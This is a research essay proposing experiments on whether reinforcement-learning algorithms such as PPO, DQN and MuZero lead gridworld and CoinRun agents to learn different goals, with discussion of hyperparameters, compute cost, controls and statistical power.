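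Dividing every reward by the same number changes how much reward counts relative to the entropy bonus, the extra term that encourages varied actions, even though the same policy still earns the most reward. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.01, roughly the return lost by wasting one step when the coin is worth 10 points and γ is 0.999. With an entropy bonus of weight k, the ideal policy is exp(0.01/k) times as likely to choose the better action as the other. Langosco and colleagues set k to 0.01, which gives the better action a probability of 73%. If normalization divides the rewards by 10, the probability falls to 52%. PPO programs often also rescale the advantages, which would change these figures again.

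DQN has no entropy bonus, and usually explores by taking a random action with some probability ε. It learns the value of always taking the best action, as if it were going to stop exploring. PPO learns the value of what its agent actually does, including the random actions. Suppose a 10-point reward lies at the end of a 10-step path beside lava, one of the four possible moves is fatal at each step, and ε is 0.1. A noisy agent survives the path about 78% of the time, so the path is worth about 7.8 points to it. A safe route that takes 50 steps longer is worth about 9.5. An algorithm that accounts for the noise should learn the safe route, while DQN should learn the short one. If a test level had a coin beside the lava, the agent trained to take the safe route might leave the coin alone to avoid the lava.

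In a gridworld, a researcher can calculate the best route through each test level under each algorithm's own objective. Keeping only the levels where the best route is the same under every objective would prevent most differences between the objectives from being mistaken for differences in learned goals. It would not remove every effect, because the objectives could also have changed what the agents learned during training.

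### What an algorithm's name leaves out

*A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) showed that A2C is PPO with particular settings, although most software libraries offer them as two algorithms. The probability ratio that PPO clips equals 1 at the start of each batch, so if PPO makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect and the gradient is identical to A2C's.

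Huang and colleagues confirmed this in CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. They gave PPO the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size as A2C, and switched off the features that A2C lacks. After 3,000 steps the two programs had produced the same network. They point out that earlier comparisons of A2C with PPO therefore essentially compared two sets of PPO settings.

The reverse problem arises when two studies use the same name for different settings. The two main PPO studies of the testbeds share a discount factor but differ in much else:

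| Setting | Langosco and colleagues | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Steps per game in each batch | 256 | 128 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 5 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 0.001, or 0.01 in Keys and Chests |

Engstrom and colleagues measured how much such details can matter. They compared PPO with TRPO, an older method that directly limits how far each update may move the policy. The standard PPO program contained nine additions that the core algorithm does not require, such as reward scaling, a special way of setting the initial weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. The researchers ran both algorithms with and without additions of this kind on three simulated robots. Each figure below is an average reward over at least 80 agents:

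| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Switching the algorithm changed the average by at most 242 points in Walker2d, 99 in Hopper and 224 in Humanoid. The additions changed it by up to 557 points in Walker2d, about 420 in Hopper and 444 in Humanoid. In Humanoid, TRPO did better than PPO with the additions and worse without them. Clipping, PPO's defining feature, was also dispensable. A version with well-chosen additions and no clipping beat the plain clipped version on all three robots, although the researchers had searched more settings for the unclipped version.

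*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) also tested minimal and fuller versions of PPO and TRPO, and found TRPO consistently ahead in both. This conflicts with the Walker2d result above, where PPO was ahead once both algorithms had the additions, although both comparisons were careful.

Both studies measured reward, and a detail may change reward without changing the goal the agent learns. But Engstrom and colleagues also found that the additions changed how learning proceeded. In Humanoid, the policy changes per update grew as training went on with plain PPO, while with the additions they peaked about halfway through and then shrank. If early learning influences which goal an agent learns, details like these could also influence that goal, though neither study tests this.

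The experiment should include a minimal and a full version of at least two algorithms. Doing this for PPO and DQN with one network adds 40 runs. If agents trained with the two versions of PPO differ in their goals as much as PPO agents differ from DQN agents, the researcher should attribute the goals to particular settings and not to "PPO".

### What to hold equal

Researchers usually give each algorithm the same number of environment steps, which favours algorithms that learn more from each step. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' gridworlds, PPO made 20 updates from each batch of 32,768 steps, or about 122,000 updates in 200 million steps. An algorithm that made one update from each of these batches, as A2C does, would make only about 6,100, and would need 4 billion steps to match PPO's total. DQN and MuZero can reuse experience many more times than PPO. Equal step counts disadvantage evolution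 strategies most, because these methods reduce a whole episode to a single score.

Giving each algorithm equal computation would reverse much of this. Evolution strategies and PPO use little computation per step, so they can train on many steps if the game runs fast. MuZero may run its network dozens of times before each move, so it would train on far fewer. The result would also depend on how well each implementation suits the hardware.

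Giving every algorithm the same number of tuning trials, such as 20, would still favor those with few sensitive settings. PPO would also start from settings that earlier researchers had already found to work on these games. Whatever the number of trials, the researcher should choose settings by the score on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree. Choosing by the test score would select for the intended goal, which would favor algorithms with more settings to try.

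The best main comparison is probably between agents with equal training scores, for example when each first reaches 95% of the best possible return on the training levels. This removes most of the difference in skill, but it gives slow learners more experience. It also stops fast learners early, and their goals might have changed with more training even if their scores had not. Algorithms that never reach the target would drop out, and if an algorithm reaches it with only some seeds, those runs may not be typical. The researcher should save each agent at regular intervals, so that the same runs can also be compared at equal numbers of training steps, and should report how many runs never reached the target.

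Algorithms that reuse old data learn from a different mix of situations than algorithms that don't, even when both train on the same levels for the same number of steps. Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and a new maze starts whenever an episode ends. An agent that always goes to the corner finishes an ordinary maze in 15 steps but uses all 128 steps when the cheese is elsewhere. About 8% of its experience then comes from the 1% of mazes where going to the corner fails. Once the agent learns to fetch the cheese in 15 steps everywhere, that share drops to 1%. PPO's next batch would reflect the change, but DQN would keep learning for some time from stored data in which the share is still 8%. DQN would therefore get more evidence against the proxy of going to the corner from the same mazes.

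Prioritized experience replay, a common addition to DQN, strengthens this effect by replaying surprising experiences more often. It could act much like the regret-based methods that select distinguishing levels, but the results would attribute its effect to the update rule. The main experiment should leave it out and record, for every algorithm, what share of the data in each update comes from distinguishing levels. When training contains no such levels, the share is zero for every algorithm, so that condition is the cleanest test of inductive bias.

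### What it would cost

Each PPO run in Langosco and colleagues' arcade games took about 30 hours on an Nvidia V100 GPU. At that rate, 200 runs would take 6,000 GPU-hours for one game and one set of training levels, or about a month on eight GPUs. Repeating the runs with four different proportions of distinguishing levels would raise the total to 24,000 GPU-hours. The true figure would be higher, because MuZero uses more compute per step than PPO.

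The gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues need much less compute. They are written in JAX, a Python library that can run the game and the learner together on a GPU. A PPO run took about 40 minutes on an A100, a newer Nvidia GPU, in each of the two cheese games and 60 minutes in Keys and Chests. For one cheese game and one set of training levels, 200 runs would take about 133 hours. All three games with four shares of distinguishing levels would take about 1,900 hours if every algorithm took as long as PPO, and about 5,200 if MuZero took ten times as long. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used about 3,900 hours for their own study, so a similar group could manage the larger figure.

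Tuning could take more compute time than the main runs. Trying 20 settings with three seeds each, for all ten combinations of algorithm and network, takes 600 runs. Those runs would take 400 hours in a cheese game and 18,000 hours in an arcade game.

The gridworlds save time partly by removing things that could affect an agent's goal. The agent receives a grid for each type of object instead of an image, so it does not have to learn to tell a coin from a wall. This rules out the colour-channel effects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in the pixel maze. The gridworlds also have a fixed size, simpler layouts than the original mazes, and no enemies or difficult jumps.

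A sensible compromise is to run the full experiment in the gridworlds and then test the largest difference in CoinRun. The CoinRun test would take about 1,500 V100-hours for two algorithms with one network and 25 seeds each, if every run needed as much compute as PPO. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze could serve as an intermediate step, since it keeps the pixels and agents train in it in about 40 minutes.

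### Controls and predictions

Cheese on a Dish can provide a control with a known answer if the dish has one channel instead of the usual six and every training level puts the cheese and the dish on the same square. The two channels then always contain the same information, and neither has an advantage in the network's initial weights. Over many seeds, each algorithm's agents should therefore choose the cheese about half the time when a test separates it from the dish. A split of 15 to 5 or worse happens by chance in only about 4% of sets of 20 runs, so a larger imbalance would suggest an error in the code. The researcher could then give the dish six channels in some runs and the cheese six in others. If an algorithm responds to the number of channels, its agents' preference should reverse. In a game with pixels, swapping the objects' colours would serve the same purpose.

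A comparison should also train half its runs on mirrored levels, with the cheese in the bottom right corner, so that tie-breaking isn't mistaken for a learned preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the mouse's moves in the order up, left, down, right, and their proxy is the top left corner. If a DQN program breaks ties by taking the first action on such a list, an agent with no preference would move up and might seem to head for that corner.

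Training each algorithm with several different shares of distinguishing levels would reveal more than using a single share, as with the cheese regions in the corner maze. Shares of 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would cover most of the range in which the PPO agents' behavior changed. Additional runs using only distinguishing levels would provide reference agents for each algorithm.

The researcher should fix the measures, the number of seeds, the rule for excluding unskilled agents and the main predictions before training the final agents. One prediction could be that skilled DQN agents stop at CoinRun's passable wall more often than PPO agents do. Comparing five algorithms in pairs takes ten tests. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one gave p < 0.05. A threshold of 0.005 per test would keep the chance of any false positive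 near 5%.

The main patterns of results would have different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Algorithms differ with both networks, with no distinguishing levels and equal training scores | The algorithms have different inductive biases |
| Algorithms differ with one network only | The bias belongs to a combination of algorithm and network |
| Algorithms differ only when some training levels are distinguishing | They differ in how thoroughly they optimize, or in how much of that evidence they learn from |
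| Algorithms differ at equal steps but not at equal training scores | They are at different stages of learning |
| Two versions of PPO differ as much as PPO and DQN | Settings matter at least as much as the type of algorithm |
| No clear differences anywhere | Any effect is too small for this experiment to detect |

With 40 runs per algorithm and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two algorithms is about 22 percentage points. Even if the observed rates were equal, a real difference of 15 points would still be quite possible.

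### Would the results carry over to larger systems?

A 13-by-13 maze has little in common with the tasks of a large AI system. The networks trained on it are tiny, the possible goals are few, and the researcher chose the proxy. An algorithm that trains agents to seek the cheese in this maze might train a network a million times larger to pursue the wrong goal.

This objection is right about rankings of algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO with the additions beat TRPO on one simulated robot and lost to it on another in the same simulator. If a ranking by reward does not carry over from Walker2d to Humanoid, nobody should expect a ranking by learned goals to carry over from a maze to a language model.

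The experiment could still show that the choice of algorithm can change the goal an agent learns. If PPO and DQN agents with the same network, reward, training levels and skill reliably pursued different goals, then the reward and training levels would not be enough to determine the goal. Anyone who assumed they were enough for a larger system would need to explain why size makes the difference. A negative result would not show that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant in larger systems, because those systems could have biases that small ones lack.

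Repeating the comparison that showed the largest difference, with networks 4 and 16 times as wide, would give some evidence about whether the difference depends on network size. If the gap between PPO and DQN shrank steadily as the networks grew, there would be less reason to expect it in large systems. If it stayed the same or widened, there would be a stronger case for testing it in a larger system, though even the widest of these networks would still be much smaller than current models.
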